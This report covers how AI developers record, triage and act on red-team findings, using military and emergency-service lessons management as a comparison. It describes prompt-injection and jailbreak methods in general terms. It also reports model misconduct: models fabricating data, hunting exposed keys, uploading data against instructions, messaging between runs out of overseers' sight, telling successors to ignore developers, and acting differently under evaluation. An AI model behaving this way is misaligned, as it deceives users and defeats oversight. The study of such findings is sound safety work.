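# How AI developers learn, or fail to learn, from red-team findings

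## What it means for an organization to learn from a test

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use it on the large models behind their chatbots and software agents. For example, a tester may try to talk a model into explaining how to make a weapon, or hide an instruction in a web page to see whether an agent that reads the page will follow it. A finding is a successful attack that the tester has written down.

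For a red-team finding to lead to an improvement, somebody has to work out why the model failed, decide what to change, make the change and check the result. The finding can be dropped at any of these steps. Armies and emergency services have had the same difficulty learning from their exercises and operations for decades, and much of the vocabulary for describing the problem comes from them.

### How red teams test AI models

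Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began using red teams to attack classified systems. Security red teams usually try to break into a particular network, while AI red teams mostly target the model's behavior. They learn what the model is not supposed to do, then try one strategy after another until it does it.

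*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six publicly reported exercises and found that companies used hand-picked experts in fields such as law or national security, crowds recruited online or at a live event, and language models as attackers. The choice of attacker affected which risks were found. Crowd workers on a time limit kept returning to whatever was easy to break, so risks that take more work to expose could go untested. Experts had looser limits and sometimes a version of the model without its protections, and they examined their chosen risks in more detail.

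Automated attackers now do much of the red teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model in September 2026, describes attacks written by other models, new rounds of automated red teaming, and 1,810 curated attacks from an outside firm, Gray Swan. The Gray Swan attacks hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0 percent against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

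Red teams can start before a model has any protections and continue after its release. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes what a developer gains and loses at each point. Testing an early version can influence post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves, but that version differs from what customers will get, and the findings may be out of date by launch. After release, testers can examine the complete product, including its monitoring and enforcement, but the public is already using it by the time they find a serious problem.

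Testers usually hand over a set of records. Each contains a prompt and the model's answer, or a whole conversation, along with a category, a risk rating and notes explaining the rating. One exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined produced a public dataset of 38,961 attacks. Such a collection is a good source of examples, but it is a poor estimate of how often a model fails in ordinary use because the testers were looking for failures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that Anthropic calls red teaming a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative tests.

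### What a clean result is worth

One successful attack shows that a model can fail, but an unsuccessful attack shows much less, because another wording, or the same wording on another day, might have worked. CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, concluded after a workshop on AI testing that red teaming can prove a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and that its results are a snapshot under specific conditions. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) holds that even several rounds of training and red teaming give no dependable guarantee, since attackers still find ways around models that have been through them.

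It would be wrong to conclude that a clean result is worthless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much it is worth. Suppose that a model either fails on a share *p* of prompts or, if the developer's improvements worked, on half that share. After *n* independent prompts without a single failure, the odds that the model is the worse one shrink by the factor

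((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

AdvBench, a well-known public test set, has 520 prompts. A model that fails on one prompt in 100 would get through a test of that size without a failure about 0.5 percent of the time, and a model that fails on one in 200 would do so about 7 percent of the time. A clean run is therefore strong evidence for the lower failure rate, shifting the odds toward it almost fourteenfold. If the two possible rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the chances of a clean run are 59 and 77 percent, and the odds shift by a factor of only 1.3. At rates around one in 100,000, the odds hardly shift.

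More prompts help up to a point. By Kaur's calculation, even 100,000 trials without a failure cannot halve the odds that a model is unsafe if the failure rate is below roughly one in 70,000. Nobody has good measurements of how rare the most dangerous failures are, so some may be that rare. Better attacks are more efficient. If a method succeeds 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list do at the one-in-1,000 rate. A method that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often cannot distinguish between them, however high its success rate.

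The arithmetic also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. Some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to the press release for the International AI Safety Report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). OpenAI placed off-limits targets beside very hard hacking exercises to see whether a model would attack them as a shortcut. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, but OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

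### From an observation to a lesson learned

People often say they have "learned the lessons" of an event when all they have is a list of complaints. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience publishes guidance for the country's emergency services. Its *Lessons Management* (2019) separates four stages: observation, insight, lesson identified, and lesson learned. Military organizations also use this sequence widely. An invented finding can show how it would work at an AI company.

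An observation is a record of one noteworthy thing that somebody saw, heard or experienced. For example, a red teamer asks a model to write an email that poses as a bank and requests the reader's password, and the model refuses. The red teamer then pastes in a similar email in English and asks for a Portuguese translation, and the model writes a fluent one. The red teamer records the date, the model version, both prompts and both answers. Under AIDR, each observation should contain one idea, use a role in place of a name, and give enough context for a stranger to understand it later.

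An insight is a deduction from several observations on the same theme. AIDR's general rule is to have at least three observations, from more than one source, because a single one may be an aberration, but one is enough when the risk is high. In the invented case, a second tester gets the model to translate a fake delivery notice into Polish, and a third gets it to translate a fraudulent invoice into Spanish. The insight is that the model declines to compose fraudulent messages but will translate them. This defines the problem without proposing a solution. AIDR observes that lessons managers regularly have to deal with colleagues who go straight from one observation to a solution.

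A lesson identified adds a cause and a workable course of action, and someone with the authority to approve the change must accept it. Staff at the company investigate the translations and find that the written rule on fraud mentions only "creating" deceptive messages. The people who labeled training examples had followed that rule and marked translations as harmless. The staff propose to reword the rule, relabel the examples and add translation requests to the standard tests. The head of the safety team agrees, but the model still translates scam emails at this point.

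The lesson becomes a lesson learned when the company has made the change and shown that it works. The next version must refuse to translate scam emails, including in languages the new training examples did not cover, while still translating a genuine letter from a bank, and the version after that must do the same. AIDR's criterion is that the original observation no longer occurs, and it allows several years for a change to take hold across an organization. Learning a lesson in this sense is hard even with practice. The handbook quotes a 2011 guide from the US Army's lessons-learned center, which says that after more than 25 years of focused effort, the Army still struggled to learn lessons it had already identified. The guide adds that a lesson often has no obvious owner.

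### Correcting an error and changing the rule behind it

The company in the example could have stopped much earlier, after blocking the Portuguese email, confirming that the prompt no longer worked and recording the problem as fixed. The organizational theorist Chris Argyris called that kind of repair single-loop learning. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Argyris (1982) wrote that an organization learns to the extent that it identifies and corrects errors, which it can do in two ways. A thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit uses single-loop learning when it turns the heat on or off to hold that temperature, because it leaves the setting alone. A thermostat that could question whether 68 was the right setting would be capable of double-loop learning.

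When a company blocks one harmful answer, it is doing single-loop learning, because it corrects the model to follow the existing rule. If it asks why the rule exempted translations and then rewrites the rule, it is doing double-loop learning. It is also doing double-loop learning if it asks why the red team's test plan covered almost nothing but English and changes how it draws up such plans. Many errors need only single-loop learning, and an organization that reconsidered its goals after every error would get little done. The military usually works out which kind a failure needs through an after-action review, a structured discussion soon after an event of what was meant to happen, what happened and why.

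Argyris thought that almost all learning in organizations is single-loop, and that most organizations suppress double-loop learning without realizing it. He advised a large newspaper whose senior managers treated one another as rivals. They insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would end the rivalry. A year after the newspaper introduced both, certain errors had disappeared, but the harder ones were hidden in the new system. This is one consultant's account, so it illustrates the mechanism but cannot show how common it is. An AI developer that patches every reported prompt could easily end up in the same position, with a falling count of known attacks but an unchanged rule that keeps letting new ones through.

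Majumdar and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI red teaming in general. They say red teaming began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, and that AI companies have narrowed it to finding flaws in models they have already built. They want red teams to also examine the development process and the incentives around it. At OpenAI, at least, the larger question can come up after a campaign. Ahmad and colleagues report that staff sort the examples by whether an existing policy covers them. Where none does, staff have to decide whether to write a new policy or change what they want the model to do.

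### Where a finding has to arrive

A developer can respond to a finding by changing how it trains a model, what its written policy requires of the model, or whether, when and to whom it releases the model. Most serious findings require more than one of these changes.

Training can change a model's behavior in many situations, including some that nobody tested, but it makes bad answers rarer without ruling any particular one out. Written policy can settle what the model should do in a disputed case, but it has no effect on the model until somebody trains or filters according to it. If nobody yet knows how to fix a weakness, developers can contain it by delaying deployment, restricting access or adding safeguards (protections outside the model's own training, such as filters and monitoring), but the weakness stays in the model.

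OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes changes in all three places. During an earlier evaluation of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI drew on the incident, along with the results of red teaming and other tests, while preparing Astra for release. It trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. On the company's set of jailbreak tests, which try to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits on what the model may help with for accounts it judged to be higher risk. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first offered the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. The account does not match individual findings to individual changes,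 so an outsider cannot follow any one finding from start to finish.

### How far the comparison with armies and emergency services goes

Like emergency services, AI developers most need to learn from events that are rare and unwanted. A fire service cannot wait for a catastrophic fire to find out whether its radio procedures work, so it runs exercises, and AIDR accepts a simulated exercise as a test of whether a change has succeeded. A red-team campaign likewise lets a developer test its safeguards, and any changes to them, without waiting for a serious incident.

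Staff turnover is a common problem too. The Australian handbook lists retaining departing experts' knowledge as a basic task of knowledge management. AI companies reorganize quickly. Calcalist, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of the company's models, during a wave of executive departures. When a team like that breaks up, its understanding of old findings survives only in written records, in tests that others still run, and in the memory of whoever stays.

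The comparison is weaker for checking a fix, because a brigade can't fight the same fire twice. In one of AIDR's cases, an agency rewrote its procedure for bushfire warnings after two large fires, and only in the following fire seasons did its staff report that the new procedure was clearer. A developer can repeat an attack on the corrected model the same afternoon, thousands of times if it wants a reliable estimate of how often the attack works. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and simulated the model's behavior on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. A developer therefore has less excuse than a fire service for leaving a lesson at the "identified" stage.

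Rapid replacement of models makes it harder for a developer to retain what it learns. A firefighter who has learned a new procedure brings it to the next season, but a model's trained habits do not automatically pass to its successor. OpenAI strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch between February and September 2026, and it added two models to Astra's system card less than three weeks after the card appeared. Ahmad and colleagues caution that red-team results lose relevance as models and products change. If a change takes several years to settle into an organization, as AIDR allows, the model that prompted it may be long out of service by then. The developer has to keep the lesson in its training data, rules and tests, or the next red team may report the same fault.

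## Recording a finding and giving it an owner

The red teamer who discovers a fault usually cannot fix it. The people who can, such as the staff who run post-training or maintain a filter, did not see the attack and may not hear of it for weeks, by which time the model may have changed. They depend on what the red teamer wrote down. Somebody must then decide how urgent the finding is and who has to deal with it, a step security teams call triage.

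### What the tester writes down

OpenAI described its records of red-team findings in a November 2024 white paper by Ahmad and colleagues. It told outside red teamers to document their findings, usually in a set format, partly so that staff could add good attacks to the existing safety tests. The company has probably changed its practice since then, but the fields it listed are still a sensible place to start.

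The first field needs the exact text of the prompt and response, because a small change in wording can decide whether a model refuses. In the previous section's example, an imaginary model refused to write a scam email but agreed to translate one. The record would include both the English original and the Portuguese translation, because a note that "the model translates scams" would not show the next person how the tester did it. Ahmad and colleagues expected records to become more elaborate as models had longer conversations, handled sound and images, and used other software. For an agent, the record should also cover the pages it read, the commands it ran and the replies it received, since the harm may happen midway through a run, even if the final summary is polite and accurate.

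The second field is the category, which often determines which team sees the finding. Some findings belong in two categories. When red teamers tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can speak, they found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. Voice imitation can help a fraudster, but this was also an ordinary product fault, because the assistant should have kept to its preset voice. If a tester had filed it only under sound quality, the people who work on fraud might not have seen it. OpenAI suggests planning each area of testing by asking what the risk is, who it affects, and who or what poses it. The answer also makes a better category than a single word. For the scam email, the category would be loss of money to the people who receive it, caused by a user who means harm.

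The tester then records the risk level, on a numbered scale or as low, medium or high, with notes on how they chose it. One tester might rate the scam email "medium" because each victim loses a modest sum, while another rates it "high" because a criminal could send a million of them. Without the notes, nobody can tell whether the two disagree about the facts or only about what "high" means. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the developer may differ over what counts as safe behavior. They also expect rating to get harder as models improve, since judging answers in an advanced field takes expertise. A tester who cannot judge an answer about virology should write that down, because otherwise a "medium" entered out of uncertainty looks just like one that an expert chose.

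### What another team needs to repeat the attack

Those fields show that something went wrong once. To reproduce it, another team also needs the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and a list of the safeguards that were on.

The record should identify the model version as well as the product's public name, because a developer can replace the model behind the name. It is just as important to record which safeguards were active, since a filter in the finished product may catch an attack that works on an early model without protections. When an attack on the product fails, the record should state which layer stopped it. Otherwise, a later team may relax a filter without knowing that it was the only layer blocking the attack.

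The settings include the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), the tools the model could use, and the temperature, which controls how random its choice of each word is. The tester should also record how they accessed the model, because a result from one access method may not carry over to another. OpenAI's testers have used a programming interface (API), the consumer product, and platforms that show several answers side by side.

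A full record for the scam email might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt and response | English scam email with a request to translate it into Portuguese; full text attached |
| Category | Fraud: loss of money to recipients, caused by a malicious user |
| Risk level | Medium |
| Reason for level | Fluent result, but free translation tools can do the same job |
| Model version | Test version of March 3 |
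| Settings | No system prompt, no tools, default temperature |
| Attempts | Same prompt 20 times, 17 translations |
| Safeguards on | The model's trained refusals only; fraud filter off |

The record should include the number of attempts, which testers may be tempted to leave out, especially after a long search for one success. Suppose an attack works 5 percent of the time. A colleague who tries it ten times has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing it fail every time, and may reject a real finding as impossible to reproduce. The colleague would need 59 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it work at least once. If the record shows two successes in 40 attempts, the colleague knows to plan for many tries. The record should also show whether the tester sent one prompt 40 times or 40 different prompts once each. The first gives a rough estimate of how often that prompt works, while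 the second shows how many prompts the tester had to try to find one that worked.

### Confirming findings and merging duplicates

Triage begins with confirming the finding. Someone reruns the attack, first on the version in the record and then on the current one. The UK Resilience Academy's *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance* (2024), a voluntary guide for government departments and emergency services, calls this stage "connect, check, challenge". Staff go back to people who were at the event, ask them to check the main points and invite them to challenge the conclusions. At an AI company, that would mean calling the tester before rejecting a finding. The company's staff also have to decide whether a written rule covers the behavior, which can take much longer than rerunning the attack.

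The next step is to find duplicates, because a hundred successful prompts may come from one fault. Red teamers working on DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, got past its defenses against sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", which describe something that looks like the forbidden subject without naming it. A tester can report a successful prompt for each new synonym, but they all exploit a weakness the developer already knows about. OpenAI strengthened the defenses before releasing the system.

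A merged entry should keep every original report, because the people who later check the fix will want all the examples, and the number of testers who found the same weakness independently is a clue to how easily the public will find it. Reports can also be merged too soon. The scam translations into Portuguese and Polish look like one fault, but if they are combined before anyone knows the cause, the entry could be marked as fixed after a repair that works only in Portuguese.

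The UK guide recommends a single register in which each lesson has its own code, a theme such as training or policy, and the risk it relates to. Staff can then look for problems that recur under different descriptions. An AI developer could do the same with findings from several red teams if the teams all use the same register.

### Ranking findings when the numbers are uncertain

A developer without enough engineers to fix every finding at once has to decide which to fix first. The UK Resilience Academy suggests scoring each problem from 1 to 5 on how likely it is to recur and from 1 to 5 on how much damage it would do, then adding the two scores. A 5 for impact means a critical failure with a probable death, and a 5 for likelihood means the problem will keep recurring unless somebody acts.

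This is quick, but adding the scores can produce odd ties. A probable death that is unlikely to happen again scores 5 + 1 = 6, the same as a trivial nuisance that happens all the time. The guide offers its table as an example and lets organizations define their own priority levels. An AI developer would have good reason to do so, because the number of people who use a model can vary from a few testers to hundreds of millions.

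The developer wants to know how much harm to expect if it does nothing, and multiplying gives a better estimate of that. Suppose it has three findings and can fix only one this month. It gives each kind of harm a number of points per case, then multiplies those points by the number of users exposed and each user's chance of being involved in a case that month.

| Finding | Points per case | Users exposed | Chance per user | Expected cases | Score |
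|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot translates scam emails | 2 | 50 million | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Chatbot gives a wrong dose of a children's medicine | 20 | 20 million | 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Agent sends a user's passwords to a stranger | 50 | 1 million | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 1,000 |

The scam emails come first and the passwords last, but the chance in the last row combines a measurement with a guess. The password attack depends on a hidden instruction in a web page, which the agent obeyed in 8 of the red team's 20 attempts, or 40 percent. Nobody has counted such pages on the web, so the triage team guessed that one user in 20,000 would have an agent open one in a given month. That gives 50 encounters and 20 thefts a month.

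If the true figure is one user in 1,000, there will be 1,000 encounters and 400 thefts. The score rises to 20,000, and the password finding moves from last place to first. The attack is no more effective than before, and every other number in the table is the same.

The team can settle this without an exact figure. The passwords overtake the scam emails at 200 thefts a month, which takes 500 encounters, or one user in 2,000. The team can look for evidence of whether the true rate is above or below that, for instance by checking a sample of the pages that agents have opened. It should repeat the estimate later, because criminals who hear about the attack may start planting pages.

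The points reflect a value judgment, and a different judgment could also change the order. The method is weakest for findings that could contribute to mass deaths, because the developer would be multiplying an enormous harm by a tiny probability that nobody has measured. For those, it makes more sense to send every confirmed finding above a certain severity straight to a senior person, whatever its likelihood score.

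### Naming the person who has to act

The UK guide distinguishes the "lesson owner", the organization or department that identified the problem, from the "implementation action owner", who is responsible for fixing it. At an AI company, the lesson owner would usually be the red team, and the implementation action owner would usually be a training or safeguards team. Naming both in a register makes it harder for each to assume that the other is handling the problem.

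Some repairs need several teams. Fixing the scam translations, for example, takes work from policy, data and testing. The guide suggests dividing such work into pieces with clear owners, putting them all on one plan, and using a tracker to follow progress. It would still be wise to make one person responsible for the whole repair, because the model could go on translating scams even after all three teams finish their tasks.

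The guide's sample recommendation shows how specific an assignment can be. It comes from an imaginary exercise in which senior staff were slow to approve warnings to the public. Within six weeks, the organization must review the approval procedure, update it where necessary and practice the changes in a small exercise. The head of communications must receive a report on what has changed. A finding about a model could likewise come with a deadline, a piece of work, a test and somebody who expects the result. It is harder to decide what evidence should be enough to close the finding.

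The owner of a finding also needs the power to act on it. According to the guide, a lack of authority, or of interest among senior decision-makers, can limit progress. Assigning a finding to an engineer achieves little if that engineer cannot order a training run or delay a launch.

Not every finding needs to be fixed. The UK register has a "No Action" status, and staff can record their reasons beside it. For AI findings, the entry should also name the person who accepted the risk, because it is easier to accept a fault when nobody has to sign for the decision. The entry should also give a date for reviewing that decision. The UK Resilience Academy recommends reviewing priorities when similar problems appear elsewhere or when staff, structures or outside conditions change. For example, a developer could reasonably accept a weakness in a chatbot with no tools but find it unacceptable after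 connecting the same model to users' email.

### What happened to the US military's lessons

The US armed forces spent decades building systems to record and share lessons, and for much of that time they kept making the same mistakes. Thomas and Schultz (2015), in *Lessons about Lessons*, trace the history of the joint program, which covers lessons that affect more than one service. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the military's systems for following up on exercises were ineffective, and it recommended a database open to everyone. In 1985 it reported no progress on the database and listed three elements of a successful program:

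- People capture and report observations and problems.
- The organization records this information and shares it.
- A venue exists to ensure that the problems are being resolved.

The third element was especially hard because the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, had no authority to order action across the services. An Army unit could report that its radios did not work with the Air Force's, but it could not make the Air Force change anything. A 1986 law gave the Joint Chiefs' chairman more power over such matters. The chairman's staff then set up a lessons center with a reporting system and a database, alongside a program for correcting problems, so on paper it had all three elements.

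In 1995 the auditors found that units were still repeating many of the same mistakes in major exercises and operations. Some of these mistakes could lead to friendly fire or to bombs and missiles missing their targets. The auditors concluded that the military could not be sure it was addressing its significant problems or spending its resources on the most serious ones. When the chairman's staff asked commands what needed fixing, the commands requested better software and online access, but also analysis and a focus on correcting significant problems.

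The database was also less useful than one might expect from its size. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the secretary of defense asked what US forces had learned from fighting terrorism in previous years. Staff searched the database and asked the whole force for more information. They took about three months to reply, and their answer was still inadequate. In early 2003, when planning for the invasion of Iraq was nearly finished, the lessons center had one government employee and ten contractors.

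During the Iraq war, the military set up a stronger forum for handling lessons. A new team of more than 30 officers collected lessons inside the headquarters running the war, and about 24 analysts supported them from Virginia. Their report described problems that the commander there lacked the power to solve. In October 2003 the director of the Joint Staff began chairing a committee of senior officers that passed each problem to the part of the military that could deal with it and reviewed progress every quarter. Thomas and Schultz credit the report with winning support from top leaders, but they don't measure whether mistakes became less frequent.

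Sharing also improved. More than 30 separate lessons-learned systems had appeared since the mid-1980s, and in 2008 the military launched a common one to replace them. Despite an order to use it, only about half of the organizations that had installed it were active users that August. By 2014 it had more than 111,000 users and held over 295,000 observations. Yet a year later some organizations still resolved problems faster than others, and the program had no agreed minimum standards for measuring how quickly they did so.

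An AI developer could keep a good register of findings and still fail to fix them. A red team can report a fault, but the team responsible for the repair has its own deadlines and a manager who may be judging it on the next launch. Unless somebody senior to both teams regularly reviews overdue findings and can reassign people or delay a release, the owner can leave a finding open for months without breaking any rule.

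### OpenAI's procedure for misbehavior by its models

Findings also come from outside red teams. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a procedure for misalignment, which is when a model acts against what its developers or users intended, whether or not anyone is attacking it. The company had recently confirmed that its agents had filled a dormant German wiki with their own posts, and it had promised new rules within weeks. It published the framework with six reports of unexpected or worrying behavior.

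*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's process for disclosing such incidents. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days and one that needs a "minor investigation" within 12. A "larger investigation" takes longer and will generally involve other companies or people. OpenAI may issue a first notice before an investigation ends, and may delay the details to meet legal or security obligations. An employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

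Three of the six incidents involved concealment or invention. In the first, an unreleased model related to GPT-6 Astra summarized its own earlier work and included instructions to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In the second, models tried to hide mistakes and discrepancies between sources, and to invent missing historical data, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the third, a model that could not get some earnings figures searched public code for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and then made the figures up.

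The others involved sending information where it should not have gone. Twice, models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user, to get citations or image-search results. A group of agents put a workbook on public sites so that other agents could fetch it, despite instructions to use only local files. Models also used an internal software store at OpenAI as a message board to exchange requests and answers between training exercises that should have been separate.

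A record of one prompt and one answer would miss much of this. An investigator would need the summaries, the uploads and the traffic between runs. Late discovery may be another problem. OpenAI describes the behavior as observed in the last six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to the previous October, about eleven months before publication. Both can be true if OpenAI discovered some incidents long after they happened. In that case, a six-day deadline for publication would not shorten the longer delay before anybody notices an incident.

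The procedure gives ordinary staff a way to raise a case and sets time limits for simpler cases, both of which would have helped the early US military program. But its two deadlines are for publication, so OpenAI could meet them without fixing the fault. OpenAI's leaders also have the final say on appeals, even though the company's reputation is at stake. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

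European rules cover some incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports go to the authorities, and the public may never see them. A disused wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit any of those categories, but Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about it. Fortune also found that no US law required the company to disclose such incidents.

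### Keeping dangerous details secret

Some findings are dangerous to write down. If a red teamer discovers a new way to get weapon-making instructions out of a model, a leaked record would give others the method. Ahmad and colleagues therefore call for control of the information, strict limits on access and responsible disclosure. Limits on access can also keep the record from the engineer who maintains the relevant filter, or from a team about to release another model with the same weakness.

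During the Iraq war, a US military command had to promise that its lessons team would only support the commander running the war before the team could join the wartime headquarters. That commander benefited greatly, but Thomas and Schultz suggest that the arrangement may have disadvantaged other commands that were supporting the same war and could have used the lessons. Senior leaders took up the larger problems only after the team's report was approved for release outside the headquarters.

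OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* describes how to report a flaw in another organization's software to the people who can fix it without telling everyone else. After one security engineer finds a flaw, a second reviews it, and a program manager keeps the records and deals with the other organization. OpenAI prefers to send reports to a security email address or through a private channel, and by default it avoids public lists of bugs. It could treat a dangerous finding about one of its own models the same way, with the report going to the person responsible for the fix instead of an outside organization.

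A developer can also split the record. The open part would hold the finding's code, broad category, severity, owner and deadline. The restricted part would hold the prompts and answers. Managers could then see that a serious finding was overdue without learning how the attack works. A tester who cannot read the restricted part may still spend weeks rediscovering its contents, and someone with access to it would have to compare new reports with old ones to catch duplicates.

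Secrecy is one of several reasons that findings aren't shared. A 2013 edition of the handbook that AIDR now publishes lists others, including the pace of operations, shortages of time and resources, and the assumption that a lesson matters only to the organization that learned it. A busy team can leave a finding restricted long after the danger has passed because sharing it takes work. The restriction therefore needs an owner and a review date, just as the repair does.

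## Reviewing why a failure happened: the after-action review

Blocking only the red teamer's exact prompt does not fix the cause of the failure. The US Army looks for causes with the after-action review (AAR), a discussion among the people who took part in an event. Companies and hospitals have copied the method, and researchers have studied it dozens of times, mostly on small groups in training.

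### How the Army runs a review

Until the 1970s, a senior Army leader would lecture a unit on its mistakes after an exercise. *Enhancing your practice*, an article about debriefing in radiology, describes these critiques as subjective, usually negative and bad for the unit's performance. The Army replaced them with a discussion guided by questions, drawing partly on the work of its World War II historians, who had interviewed soldiers straight after battle to establish what had happened.

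In the US Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013), the discussion has four parts:

1. What was supposed to happen? The group goes over the commander's intent, the training objectives and the standard for each task.
2. What happened? The group reconstructs events from as many viewpoints as it can, including the enemy's.
3. What went right or wrong? The group compares its performance with the standard.
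4. How should the unit do the task next time? The group proposes changes and decides who will make them.

After destroying an enemy observation post in training, a squad can hold an informal review on the spot, using pinecones to represent its members. Leaders plan a formal review six to eight weeks ahead and allow 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon or about two hours for a battalion.

Everyone in a squad or platoon attends the review. In larger units, it may be practical to bring only the leaders and other key people, along with the commander of the force that played the enemy. At a formal review, this commander explains the enemy's plan on the same map or model, so that the unit can see how the two plans interacted.

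The facilitator is either the unit's own leader or an outside observer who knows the job. When the Army has to choose between experience and rank, it prefers experience, so it would rather have a tank platoon observed by a staff sergeant who has served as a tank platoon sergeant than by a higher-ranking sergeant who has not. Facilitators ask open questions and draw in quiet soldiers. They don't tell anyone what was good or bad, but they must keep the group from skipping over its mistakes. Afterwards they leave so the unit can talk in private.

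The group discusses what went wrong without discussing who did it. If one person's actions have to come up, soldiers say "the platoon leader" instead of "Lieutenant Wilson." The Army reasons that people remember more when they work out the causes themselves, and that a climate of criticism stops them from talking openly.

The unit should then retrain without delay. If it lacks the time or equipment, its leader must tell the soldiers that they did not meet the standard and schedule another attempt. If the unit's standard procedure was at fault, leaders rewrite it and have the unit practice the new version. *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) announces a newer Army guide with four chapters, one of which covers what must happen after the meeting.

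### Reviews, reports and investigations

People can easily confuse an after-action review with the after-action report that sometimes follows it. *Learning in the Thick of It* (Darling, Parry and Moore, 2005) examined how more than a dozen companies, nonprofits and government agencies drew lessons from their work. Most saw the review mainly as a way to collect lessons for other teams. The participants did not expect to learn anything useful themselves, and they usually didn't. The review has to help the people who take part in it, though a written report can still help others.

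A review also differs from an investigation, which may have to establish who was responsible and can end in punishment. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) counts a discussion as a debrief, its usual word for an AAR, only if the main purpose is to improve performance without punishing anyone. It cites research on job appraisals which found that raters were less accurate when they knew their ratings would affect decisions about people, and that employees who feared punishment became defensive and shared less information.

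An AI developer may need both, for instance if somebody appears to have hidden a test result. It would be sensible to hold them separately, with different people in charge, and to tell everyone beforehand which one they are attending.

### The Army's practice enemy

The Army's Opposing Force is a red team in the original military sense. When Darling and colleagues described it in 2005, it was a brigade of 2,500 soldiers in the California desert that played the enemy for units preparing for combat. Every month it fought, and almost always beat, a visiting brigade of more than 4,000 that had better equipment and knew the Opposing Force's past methods.

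Its reviews start before the battle. The commander's orders set out the task, its purpose, the thinking behind it and the result the commander wants. Subordinate leaders repeat the orders back in their own words, then rehearse on a scale model of the battlefield, walking to their positions and explaining what they expect to do. By the time fighting starts, each unit has a prediction to compare with what happens.

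During the campaign, the brigade holds dozens of reviews a week, some of them ten-minute huddles around the hood of a vehicle. The rules include "No thin skins" and "Leave your stripes at the door", and senior leaders admit their own mistakes first. At the end, the commander picks the two or three lessons most likely to matter in the next battle.

In one fight, the brigade was guarding a cave full of munitions when enemy infantry took an unexpected route and broke through. The obvious first lesson was to attack infantry before they left their trucks. The brigade's leaders expect most first lessons to be incomplete or wrong, so they worked out what this one would require. Scouts would have to find better positions from which to spot the trucks, and staff would have to use the sightings to direct artillery fire at a moving target in the dark. The brigade would then have to test whether it could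 find infantry sooner, and whether that changed the result.

The companies that copied the meeting usually left out this cycle of prediction and retesting. At a large manufacturer, a team met to review a project that had failed for the third time. After several hours, the team's leader realized that they were "discovering" the same mistakes listed in the reports on the first two failures. At a telecom company, project managers held rigorous reviews and added new steps to prevent each problem on future projects, but they did not apply the lessons to current ones. Within months, the extra checks were causing delays. A public agency sent its team leaders a questionnaire at the end of projects that had run for years. Few replied, and their answers were often too positive to be useful.

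The account explains well how the method works, but it is weak evidence that the method wins battles. Moore once commanded the Opposing Force, all three authors worked as consultants in this field, and the brigade fought on ground it knew and its opponents did not. The account also lacks a comparison with a similar brigade that did not hold reviews.

### What the experiments found

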